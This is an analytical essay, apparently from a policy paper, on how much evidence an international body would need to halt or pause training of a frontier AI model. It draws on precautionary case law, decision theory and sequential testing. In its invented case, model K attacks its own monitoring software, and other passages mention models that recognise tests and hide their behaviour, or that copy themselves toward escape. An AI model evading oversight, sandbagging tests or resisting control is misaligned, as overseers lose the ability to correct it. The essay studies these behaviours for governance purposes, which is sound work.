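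### What courts have allowed

Judges have had to decide how much evidence a precautionary measure needs. In 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics as additives to animal feed. It feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant to the drugs and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban. Pfizer had a good argument. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern, and had said the Danish data did not justify a ban.

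The court upheld the ban on antibiotic additives in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002). It held that authorities don't have to prove that a risk is real or wait for the harm to occur, as Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle*. But they may not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". They must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. If they reject their experts' opinion, they must give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. They also may not insist on zero risk, according to the court's press release, which Times Higher Education reproduced in *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

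Halting K's training would pass this test because auditors watched K try to switch off its monitoring software. Halting a model that had merely crossed the compute threshold might not. The companion case, *Alpharma*, would help the body a little with such a model. The EU had never asked its committee about Alpharma's antibiotic, but the court let it rely on the committee's opinions about the other antibiotics and on general reports about resistance. By analogy, the body could use evidence from similar models when it has little about the model it is considering halting.

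*Pfizer* is less helpful to the treaty's designers on who should decide. The court said that the committee's members had scientific legitimacy but no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility, and that scientific legitimacy is not enough to justify exercising public authority. That is another reason for governments, rather than the institutes, to set the threshold.

The precautionary principle has been less useful to parties trying to shift the burden of proof. After Uruguay authorised a pulp mill on the river it shares with Argentina, Argentina argued that the two countries' 1975 agreement about the river took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to prove that the mill would not cause significant damage, or at least share the burden equally. The International Court of Justice (2010) rejected both arguments in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*. The Court held that whoever asserts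 a fact must establish it, although the other side should help by supplying evidence that it holds. A precautionary approach might affect how judges interpret the agreement, but it did not reverse the burden.

One of the judges, Cançado Trindade, complained in a separate opinion that he could not understand why his colleagues had passed up the chance to address the principle. Other states have also tried to shift the burden of proof in litigation, so far without success, according to *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof*. Drafters who want developers to carry the burden therefore have to write that into the treaty. A 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic offers a precedent. It required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea to report studies showing that this would not endanger people or marine life.

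The ICJ was more favorable to precaution in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It agreed with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state fails in its duty of care if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". A commentary on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, highlights the Court's view that a state must do more as the harm becomes more probable and more serious.

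Druzin and colleagues had already used the tribunal's phrase to argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. The cases do not go that far. The rulings concern the environment, and a World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general law. A duty not to disregard a risk is also much weaker than a duty to halt, and a government could meet it by auditing K thoroughly and tightening the controls on it.

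### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that strong versions of the principle are useless as guides to action. He objects that they lead "in no direction at all", because every available step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Strong precaution forbids continuing K's training, because that might lead to loss of control. It also forbids halting, because a halt might delay a medicine that would have saved many lives or allow a more careless developer outside the treaty to get ahead. The principle clearly favors a halt only if one ignores these risks.

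This is a strong objection to any rule that treats a mere possibility of harm as enough reason to act. It doesn't apply to Principle 15, which only forbids using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It also doesn't apply to an action threshold calculated from the harms of both errors, even one as low as 1%, because the calculation already includes the harm that a halt would do.

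Sunstein accepts precaution against catastrophes. Druzin and colleagues point out that his later book *Laws of Fear*, which opponents of AI regulation often cite, also contains an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". He thinks a large margin of safety makes sense when people face a potentially catastrophic risk and cannot assign it a probability, as long as regulators choose the cheapest way to achieve that margin.

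### When to guard against the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner had a similar idea in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), and stated more exactly when it applies. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. As a general rule maximin is absurd, since nobody who followed it would ever cross a road. Drawing on John Rawls, Gardiner argues that it is reasonable when four conditions hold together:

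- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they can hardly accept.
- All the outcomes they consider are realistic.

Gardiner's condition that there are no reliable probabilities is fairly easy to argue for. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect do so when they say that forecasts of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to justify restrictions. In the invented case, the body has an estimate of 40% for K. The condition holds if the body distrusts that estimate. If it trusts the estimate, it doesn't need maximin and can compare expected costs, which favor a halt by a wide margin.

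How much people would give up depends on how long the halt lasts. Most could bear to lose a few months of improvements, but a permanent halt might deprive them of cures for cancer and dementia, which nearly everyone cares about. Even a few months may matter to someone who is already ill.

Continuing development could lead to an unacceptable outcome, because people might never regain control. But maximin favors a halt only if the worst outcome of halting is better than that. If a state outside the treaty might use the halt to build a system that nobody can control, both options have the same worst case, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. The body would then have to judge which disaster was more probable, and Gardiner's rule is meant for people who can't make that judgment. I think this is the weakest point in the argument for applying maximin to AI.

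Loss of control is a realistic outcome in K's case because K has already attacked its own monitoring. The claim is more debatable for a model that nobody has audited. Uuk and colleagues found the general evidence for loss of control only "weakly plausible", and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is realistic enough.

Gardiner's conditions therefore support a short halt to K's training if no outsider is close behind. They don't support a permanent stop or a halt to every large model.

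Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, answers Sunstein differently in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). Steel requires a precaution to be proportional, by which he means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the rule that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the consistent precautions.

Consistency sets a minimum for how much evidence a precautionary standard must require. Suppose, as in an earlier calculation, that a halt has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen. A rule against any action with more than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would forbid both continuing K's training and halting it, as Sunstein says. A rule set at 5% would forbid only continuing. A precautionary standard can therefore avoid Sunstein's objection if the evidence of danger from K meets its threshold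 and the evidence of danger from a halt does not. Efficiency might still rule out the halt, because Steel's principle would favor cutting K off from outside networks if that would reduce the danger as much.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

People who want a high standard of proof in AI policy usually call for "evidence-based" policy. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers wrote that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" measures. A binding halt to training would be among the most committal. Governor Gavin Newsom of California also cited the need for evidence that year when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

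Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is biased. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Some harms are much harder to measure than others, and a harm that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine flights without disaster encouraged people to neglect warnings before the tenth launch. A body that waits for strong evidence will therefore tend to overlook dangers that are new, hard to measure or embarrassing to the companies that know about them.

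Casper and colleagues also see the demand for more evidence as a familiar delaying tactic. They cite a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They add that five of the seventeen researchers who wrote *A Path* had industry ties that the article didn't disclose, including a vice president at Meta. These ties are worth knowing about, but they don't make the article's argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the evidence that smoking kills was already strong by 1965, much stronger than the evidence on loss of control is now.

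The two sides disagree less about halts than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but not process rules such as duties to register models, report incidents and document shutdown procedures, because these produce the missing evidence and impose little burden. A halt is a substantive measure, so their paper supports ordering K's developer to hand over its records on slight suspicion, but not stopping the training on that basis alone. It also shows that a treaty with a high standard for halts needs strong powers to collect evidence, because otherwise developers will benefit from keeping the body ignorant.

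In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He borrows a comparison from Heather Douglas between emergency rooms, which accept many false positives to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts, which accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks the burden of proof should depend on which error would do more harm, so he places a very heavy one on people who want to set aside warnings about AI. He was criticizing a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed such warnings as fearmongering.

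Price also uses the *Challenger* disaster as an example. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about one in 100. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster rocket supplier warned that the cold could make the seals fail and recommended waiting. NASA officials were appalled at the recommendation, and the supplier's managers overruled the engineers.

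Price suggests that an acceptable risk from AI would be at most about one in ten million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. Price proposes this as a bar for taking a risk seriously, which the body can do by auditing the model. As a threshold for halting, it would amount to a ban on capable models. The *Challenger* launch is a closer comparison to K's case than the aviation figure, because postponing one launch would have done little harm and the engineers had a specific reason to expect a specific failure.

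### The case for preponderance or more

The best arguments for a high standard are about institutions, and the simplest concerns legitimacy. A declaration would stop otherwise lawful work on the word of unelected officials. A minister could justify this to a parliament if disaster were judged more likely than not, but would find a 6% chance harder to defend, particularly when another institute estimates 1%.

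A low standard would also be easier to abuse. A government that wanted to hold back a rival's company would only have to raise some doubt about the company's model. Emergency powers need clear standards, but lawmakers often leave them vague. Ferri (2025) observes that EU law still has no well-defined concept of an emergency, although the EU's treaties contain various emergency clauses. Declared emergencies also tend to last. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it for more than four decades. If a 1% chance of losing control is enough to start a halt, officials can nearly always find enough remaining risk to prolong it.

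Whether governments comply with a declaration also depends on the evidence. The United States and China would each have to stop their own companies, and each would probably be more willing to do so if its own scientists thought the danger likely. If governments ignore a declaration, it protects nobody and the body that issued it loses credibility.

Finally, the body may be wrong about the probability. Its staff have chosen to work on AI risk and might exaggerate it. A high standard would leave a margin for that error.

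The action threshold can account for all of these considerations except legitimacy. The table adds them one at a time to the invented example, in which a halt does 1 unit of harm and losing control does 100.

| Assumption added | Probability at which the body should halt |
|---|---|
| None: halts always work and the body's estimates are accurate | 1% |
| A false alarm costs a further 2 in lost trust | 3% |
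| Governments obey a declaration only half the time | 6% |
| The body overstates the odds of danger tenfold | 39% |

A true probability of 6% means odds of 6 to 94. A body that overstates the odds tenfold would put them at 60 to 94, a probability of about 39%, so it should wait until its own estimate reaches 39%. K, at 40%, would only just qualify.

Someone who accepts all these assumptions is most of the way to a preponderance standard, and a slightly larger correction would get them there. But almost all of the increase comes from assuming that the body exaggerates, and distrust of the body is a reason for a high standard only if people know in which direction it errs. It might just as well understate the danger, because models that recognise tests can hide what they would do, and because the body's members might hesitate to stop their own countries' companies, as the World Health Organization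 hesitated over Ebola. If the body understated the odds tenfold, the 6% would fall to 0.6%.

A more-likely-than-not standard also doesn't eliminate abuse. A government that controlled an institute could have it report a 60% probability of imminent loss of control as easily as a 10% probability. Requiring institutes to publish their evidence and let other institutes repeat their tests would do more to prevent this.

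### How much evidence preponderance requires

The more-likely-than-not standard is demanding for J, the second model in the invented case. J's prior is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, so the evidence must have a likelihood ratio above 49 to bring the probability above 50%. One positive test has a ratio of only 8, but two independent positive tests have a combined ratio of 64, which raises the probability to 57% and is enough for a declaration.

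The strength of the combined evidence then depends on whether the tests are independent. Suppose both run on a cluttered computer where the monitoring software looks like a stalled program, so some harmless models shut it down to free up memory. These models fail both tests for the same reason. Each test on its own still flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones.

| Share of each test's false positives that comes from the shared flaw | Harmless models that fail both tests | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that J is dangerous if it fails both |
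|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 64 | 57% |
| A tenth | 1.8% | 35 | 42% |
| Half | 5.3% | 12 | 20% |

If the flaw accounts for a tenth of the false positives, two failed tests no longer meet the preponderance standard. The body could look for the flaw by running both tests on models everyone considers harmless and counting how often they fail together. But it would need at least several hundred such models to tell a joint failure rate of 1.8% from one of 1%, and far fewer exist above the compute threshold. K's or J's developer could therefore always say that the tests might share a flaw, and the body could seldom prove otherwise.

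Suppose 1,000 models like J, of which 20 are dangerous, are each given both tests. If the tests are independent, a body that applies a preponderance standard halts 23 models and misses 7 of the dangerous ones, at a total cost of about 740. A 20% standard gives the same results, because a model that fails only one of the two tests has a 3.5% chance of being dangerous and passes under either standard. With the small shared flaw, the 20% standard still misses 7 and costs about 750, while the preponderance standard never leads to a halt, so it misses all 20, at a cost of 2,000.

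On these figures, a 1% standard would reduce the total loss from errors further, to about 285 with independent tests. But the body would have to halt 205 of the 1,000 models to catch 19 dangerous ones, and governments probably wouldn't obey it for long.

### Standards in between

Lawyers already use standards between suspicion and preponderance. At the International Criminal Court, judges issue an arrest warrant if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the suspect committed the crime, and they convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. In 2009 they left genocide out of a warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, because an intent to commit genocide was only one of several reasonable conclusions from the evidence. Appeal judges reversed this decision in 2010 because that test amounted to requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under a "reasonable grounds" standard,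 the body could make its declaration about K even if a software fault were another reasonable explanation of K's behavior.

The phrase is a reply to people who demand certainty, and it excludes conjecture, but it is vague. K's 40% falls between the average figures that American judges gave in the two surveys for reasonable suspicion, a similar standard.

A treaty could instead require the body to describe, step by step, a credible pathway by which K could escape control, and to support each step with a kind of evidence listed in the treaty. This evidence might include test results showing that K can copy itself to other computers, the recorded attacks on its monitoring software, and an inspection showing which networks it can reach. This standard is close to what the court required in *Pfizer*. It makes abuse harder, because a government can't invent a test result as easily as it can express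 a worry, and it gives the developer specific claims to answer.

The drafters would have to say how probable the whole pathway must be. If an escape takes four steps and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all four happen is 41%. A body that checked the steps one by one would find each of them more likely than not and might declare loss of control imminent under a preponderance standard, even though the whole pathway is less likely than not. People also tend to find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. Setting a numerical minimum for the total probability of all the pathways the body has identified would deal with both problems. The 20% in the table is an invented example.

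| Standard | K, at 40% | J after one failed audit, at 14% | Objections it meets | Objections that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible indications of risk | Halt | Halt | Proof may come too late | Sunstein's paralysis; abuse; weak legitimacy |
| Reasonable grounds to believe, with no figure | Depends on who reads it | Continue | Demands for certainty; conjecture | Vagueness, which invites disputes and abuse |
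| Credible pathway with specified evidence, but no figure | Halt, if the evidence supports each step | Depends on what the audit found | Conjecture; much of the worry about abuse | Persuasive stories; dangers that nobody foresaw |
| The same, with a total probability above 20% | Halt | Continue | Those, and Sunstein's, if a halt's own risk of catastrophe is well below 20% | Unreliable probabilities; dangers that nobody foresaw |
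| Preponderance | Continue | Continue | Legitimacy; some of the worry about abuse and compliance | Missed warnings; small flaws in the tests |

A pathway requirement would be dangerous if the body had to predict the exact route, because a system more capable than its overseers might find one they had not thought of. The treaty could let the body treat repeated attacks on oversight as evidence of other, unknown routes and include those routes when it estimates the total probability. That would make the estimate more subjective, but leaving the unknown routes out would treat their probability as zero.

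A 20% standard would let J continue training, even though a 14% danger is well above the threshold for a halt based on the invented costs alone. That danger is also a plausible indication of risk, so by the reasoning of the 2025 climate opinion, governments that let J's training continue couldn't simply disregard the failed audit.

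## Taking provisional measures, and deciding when a halt should end

Under a 20% standard, J continues training after its failed audit, even though the body puts the danger at 14%. The body can still take measures milder than a halt, and it can take them earlier. Without those options, letting J continue would be alarming. A measure that imposes little burden, and that the body can withdraw next month, does little damage if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Such a measure needs less proof than a halt, so one treaty can contain several standards of proof.

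### A standard for each step

In the invented case, the action threshold for a halt is 1%, which is its cost of 1 divided by the loss of 100 that it prevents. Suppose a one-month pause costs 0.1 and has a one-in-four chance of preventing the loss. Its threshold is 0.1 / (0.25 × 100), or 0.4%. The pause is only a quarter as effective as the halt, but it needs less proof because it costs a tenth as much.

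A treaty could arrange its measures as a ladder. The limits in this one are invented.

| Step | What developers must do | What the body must show first | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Report incidents and share monitoring records | That the run is above the compute threshold | No minimum |
| Extra tests | Give the institutes access beyond the routine audit | A specific reason for suspicion | Above 1% |
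| Pause at a checkpoint | Stop at the next saved copy of the model and wait for test results | A failed test or a serious incident | Above 10% |
| Halt of one run | Stop training the model | A credible pathway to loss of control, with evidence for each step | Above 20% |
| General halt | Stop all training above the compute threshold | That the danger comes from something the runs share | Above 50% |

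Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training and can later resume training from one of these checkpoints. A pause at a checkpoint wastes time and leaves expensive chips idle, but it does not destroy any work.

J would get extra tests at 2%. At 14%, after a failed audit, it could train only as far as its next checkpoint. K would get extra tests at its original 10% and a halt at 40%. The thresholds for the two halts are higher than the direct harms alone would justify, to allow for lost trust, governments that disobey and mistakes by the body.

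The general halt needs more evidence than halting K does, and evidence of a different kind. Suppose 20 runs are above the compute threshold and halting each one costs 1. Once K's training has stopped, halting the other 19 costs another 19. Judged by costs alone, that is worthwhile only if there is more than a 19% chance that one of them would lead to a loss of control that stopping K would not prevent. K's attacks on its monitoring software are weak evidence about the other models unless their developers used similar methods or saw similar behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues found such evidence in other companies' models, which behaved much like Mythos 5.

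In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also wants regulation to get stricter in stages. Until recently Anthropic supported only transparency rules, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. He now wants mandatory outside testing for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and wants the government to have the power to block a model's release. Tougher measures would follow if AI systems came to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes. These stages depend on the state of the whole field, and a government would move between them by passing laws, whereas the deciding body would have to move a single model up or down the ladder within weeks.

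The United States already has a short delay that requires no proof of danger. An executive order from 2026 gives the government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful American models before release, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*. A review before release would come too late for a danger that arises in training, but a similar delay could be useful earlier.

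### What one more test is worth

A test is useful to the body only if some result would change what the body does. Before its audit, J has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and the test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The harm from a halt is again set at 1 and the harm from losing control at 100. The table shows the results of applying three plans to 1,000 models like J.

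| Plan | What happens | Average cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| Continue without testing | 20 losses of control | 2 |
| Halt at once | 1,000 halts | 1 |
| Test, and halt only the flagged models | 114 halts and 4 losses of control | 0.51 |

Halting at once carries a loss of 1 and testing first carries a loss of 0.51, so the test is worth up to 0.49, or about half the loss from a halt. The body should accept no more than that in evaluators' time, compute and delay to J combined.

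If the test caught only 40% of dangerous models, it would be worth nothing, because the body would have to halt J's training even after a clean result. Two such tests together would be worth only about 0.08, because two clean results would lower the probability of danger to 0.9%.

The same holds for K on the bare costs. If the probability of danger starts at 40%, one clean result from the better test would lower it only to 13%. It would take three clean results to get below 1%, so no single test is a good reason to postpone the halt.

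All of this assumes that testing causes no harm by delaying a halt. If J keeps training during the tests, it may pass the point of no return before the results arrive, making a later halt useless. Testing first is better than halting J at once only if the chance of this happening, given that J is dangerous, is below about 30%. For K, which needs three tests, the limit is about 0.3%. The body could almost never be that confident, so K's training should stop before the tests begin.

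For J, a pause at a checkpoint may be enough. If pausing during the test causes a loss of 0.1, it is worthwhile whenever J, if dangerous, would have more than about a 6% chance of passing the point of no return before the results came in.

### When to stop testing

The body also needs a rule for when it has tested enough. The statistician Abraham Wald worked one out during the Second World War for inspecting factory goods. An inspector keeps a running likelihood ratio, multiplies it by the ratio for each new result, and stops when the running ratio crosses one of two boundaries, so the number of tests isn't fixed in advance.

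The boundaries come from the error rates that people are prepared to accept. Let α be the chance of halting a harmless model and β the chance of clearing a dangerous one. Then

upper boundary = (1 − β) / α, and lower boundary = β / (1 − α).

If the treaty allows a 5% chance of a needless halt and a 1% chance of clearing a dangerous model, the upper boundary for the running ratio is 0.99 / 0.05 = 19.8 and the lower boundary is 0.01 / 0.95 = 0.0105. With the 80% test, each failure multiplies the ratio by 8 and each clean result multiplies it by about 0.22.

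| Results so far | Running likelihood ratio | What the body does |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | 8 | Tests again |
| Two failures | 64 | Halts training |
| One failure, one clean result | 1.8 | Tests again |
| Three clean results | 0.0110 | Tests again |
| Four clean results | 0.0024 | Clears the model |

A dangerous model would fail the first two tests 64% of the time, and a harmless one would pass the first four 66% of the time, so most inquiries would be short. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer tests on average. With the 40% test, justifying a halt would take three failures and clearing the model would take twelve passes.

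The boundaries do not depend on how suspicious the body was at the start. A ratio of 19.8 would raise J from 2% to 29%, and another model from 40% to 93%. If the treaty states its limits as probabilities, as the ladder does, the body should work out the boundaries for each model. For J, the 10% limit for a pause corresponds to a ratio of about 5.4, and the 20% limit for a halt to about 12. J would therefore be paused after one failed test and halted after two.

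Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the tests are independent. In the earlier example of tests with a shared flaw, two failures had a combined ratio of 35 when the flaw caused a tenth of the false positives, still above the threshold of 19.8. When the flaw caused half of them, the ratio was 12, and the body would have to keep testing.

Dependence between tests does more harm to clean results. Suppose one dangerous model in 20 recognises every test and passes them all, while each test still catches 80% of dangerous models overall. The combined ratio then never falls below about 0.07, however many tests the model passes. The body could not reach 0.0105 with these tests alone and would need another kind of evidence, such as an inspection showing that the model cannot reach outside networks.

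### Provisional measures in international courts

International judges often have to act before they know who is right. The International Court of Justice can take years to decide a case, and by then the thing in dispute may no longer exist. The court can therefore order provisional measures, which protect both sides' rights until the final judgment.

A separate opinion in a case at the International Court of Justice (2017) lists the conditions for ordering provisional measures. The Court must appear to have jurisdiction. The rights the applicant claims must be at least plausible, and the measures must have some link to them. There must also be a "real and imminent risk" that those rights will be irreparably harmed before the Court gives its final decision.

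Provisional measures require much weaker proof than a final judgment. When South Africa accused Israel of genocide in Gaza, the International Court of Justice (2024) said that it only had to decide whether the rights South Africa wanted to protect were plausible, and did not yet have to establish whether Israel had violated the Genocide Convention. It found that at least some of those rights were plausible. Israel had argued that the Court should also consider the factual claims and balance the rights of both parties. K's developer would surely make a similar argument, and it would be partly right. A plausible claim is a reason to take some provisional measure, but the choice of measure should take into account the burden on the other side.

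Provisional measures can be hard to get even when the standard for the claim is low, because the applicant must still show urgency. In 2006, Argentina asked the Court to stop construction of pulp mills on the River Uruguay, four years before the Court decided the dispute. Opinio Juris' *ICJ Rejects Argentina's Request for Provisional Measures* (2006) quotes the Court's finding that nothing in the record showed "an imminent threat of irreparable damage". Argentina applied on May 4 and the Court ruled on July 13. Ten weeks is quick for an international court, and is about as long as the deciding body takes in the invented case.

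Part of the court's reasoning would be risky to copy. The International Court of Justice (2006) said that pollution was not imminent because the mills would not open until August 2007 and June 2008. But its final judgment came in 2010, well after both dates. A body that asks only whether the danger is close today can make the same mistake. It should ask whether the danger could arrive before its next chance to act, as in the last-chance calculation for K.

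The International Court of Justice also warned that Uruguay, by continuing to build, "necessarily bears" the risk of losing later. Letting construction continue on those terms is a sensible middle course for a pulp mill, since a state that loses can dismantle it. A treaty could likewise provide that a developer continues training at its own risk and will get no compensation for a later halt. That would discourage developers from rushing to finish before a decision. It would not protect anybody else, because the developer can bear the loss of its investment but not the consequences of K's escape.

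The Court is an imperfect model in other ways. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, an article in a Columbia law journal, argues that the Court has applied its conditions inconsistently and cannot enforce its orders. In three recent cases, the Court refused measures after discussing only a few of the conditions. A treaty could at least require the deciding body to address every condition each time.

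### Provisional measures in trade law

The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health contains a more useful model. Under the agreement, governments normally need a scientific risk assessment to justify restricting imports. But Article 5.7, which Lang (2008) quotes in full, allows a government to provisionally adopt a measure "on the basis of available pertinent information" when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The government must then seek the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment, and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

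Those duties are enforceable. In 1999 the organization's Appellate Body ruled against a Japanese requirement that pest treatments be tested separately on each variety of certain imported fruits and nuts. Japan could not rely on Article 5.7, because it had neither sought the missing evidence nor reviewed the requirement within a reasonable time.

The Article would let the body pause J on the basis of a single failed audit, because better evidence does not yet exist, but the body would then have to run more tests and review the pause by a fixed date. The duty to look for evidence matters even more for a halt, because a temporary halt can be worse than continuing if researchers learn nothing during it.

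"Reasonable period" is too vague for AI, though. A government waiting for data on an insect can reasonably take years, but an AI model in training at the start of such a wait would be obsolete by the end. The treaty should state the period in weeks or months.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a provisional measure that applies automatically, so nobody has to prove that a particular model is dangerous. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes one as part of an outline for American legislation. It is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable models, which then help build even better ones.

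The proposal would bar developers from using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", a period that a qualified agency could extend substantially (quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic has adopted a voluntary version that lasts 14 days. The company may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Safety and security staff may use the new model in the meantime, Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

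Häggström, a mathematician who wants the companies to stop altogether, finds 14 days absurdly short. If AI is six generations away from the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, a 14-day wait for each generation would delay that point by only 84 days. He thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate, which would make the delay even shorter.

Häggström's arithmetic counts only the delay itself as a benefit, but a waiting period can also give evaluators time to find a problem and a public body time to respond. Even for that purpose, 14 days is too short. In the invented case, the body takes two months to decide and another month to enforce a halt. A 14-day wait would end long before the decision, and a 60-day wait would end at about the same time as it. Only the 90-day wait would last until the halt took effect.

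Anthropic has also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. It says no incident prompted the delay, and it used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company deserves some credit for this, but a binding halt needs a clearer way to end. Anthropic has not told outsiders what progress would satisfy it, and it will judge that progress itself.

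### Who must prove what to end a halt

Suppose the body halts K's training for six months. The treaty could require the developer to prove that K is safe before training resumes, or it could end the halt automatically unless the body proves again that K is dangerous. If nobody has learned anything by then, either rule can keep K halted, because the developer still cannot prove safety and the body can present the same evidence and the same 40%.

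A treaty could combine them. The developer could end the halt within the six months by showing that the danger had fallen below 5%. After six months, the halt would lapse unless the body showed that the danger was still above 20%, using evidence that included work done since the halt began. Clean results from independent 80% tests would then affect K as follows.

| Clean results during the halt | Danger from K | What happens |
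|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | The body can renew the halt if it has done the required work |
| One | 13% | The halt continues to month six, then lapses |
| Two | 3.2% | The developer can end the halt early |
| Three | 0.7% | The same, and K is also below the bare 1% threshold |

The gap between 5% and 20% keeps the body from stopping and restarting training whenever a new result slightly changes the estimate. It also puts the burden of proof on each side when that side can best meet it. The developer bears it while it has a strong reason to produce evidence quickly, and the body bears it after it has had six months to study the model.

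A 13% danger is still serious. If we compare only the losses, letting K resume would risk an expected loss of 13 to avoid a loss of 1 from the halt. Letting the halt lapse is defensible only if there are good reasons for setting the limit at 20%. K would drop only one step on the ladder, so its developer could train it only to the next checkpoint before waiting for more results.

Some opponents of long halts might want the limit to rise at each renewal, for example from 20% to 30% and then to 50%. K, at an unchanged 40%, would stay halted after the first renewal decision and resume after the second. A rising limit makes sense if each extra period of halt loses more than the last, as it probably does when improvements build on one another. Otherwise it would let K resume merely because time had passed, even though K was as dangerous as before. It would be better to change who decides. The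 institutes could renew a halt once, and after that the governments, which answer for those losses, would have to vote for each renewal.

### Lessons from treaties that ended

Similar problems arise for an agreement that limits AI development generally. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with criteria for ending the treaty entirely. The treaties mostly set out how a state may leave. Finke separates conditions for relaxing a limit, for example by raising a compute ceiling, from conditions for ending the agreement permanently, and judges each kind on four qualities.

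| Condition for relaxing the limits | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the limits are permanent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
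| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Only progress in preparedness tracks the real risk well, and experts disagree on how to measure it. Finke describes one attempt, in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If the parties to a treaty had taken the first result as proof of safety, they would have relaxed its limits too early.

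An absence of incidents is also weak evidence, because people would be using only the permitted models, while the danger would come from models the agreement prevents. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose.

A fixed time limit on a halt is easy to verify, but it lets developers prepare for the end. Developers who expected the halt to expire could stockpile chips and start building more capable models the day after it ended. Companies would also know when to lobby governments. Agreements with expiry dates can be fragile, as the New START nuclear treaty shows. The United States and Russia extended it by five years only days before it was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired.

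Finke recommends a five-year limit on training compute, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing it. The member states would have to agree to those conditions. If they failed to, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builder so far took to complete a frontier data centre.

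Five years would be far too long for a halt on K alone, but it might suit a general halt that governments adopted because nobody understood how to control the next generation of models. Putting off the exit conditions is harder to defend for K. Finke assumes a limit that covers everyone and does not depend on evidence about any one model. A declaration about K rests on specific reasons, so the body can say from the start which findings would remove those reasons.

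The terms for withdrawal need care in either case. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still do not accept it as valid. If the United States or China could leave the conditional treaty on four months' notice, either could escape a halt on one of its companies' models soon after the body imposed it. The treaty could at least keep existing halts in force until they expired, even for a state that had left.

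### How staged measures go wrong

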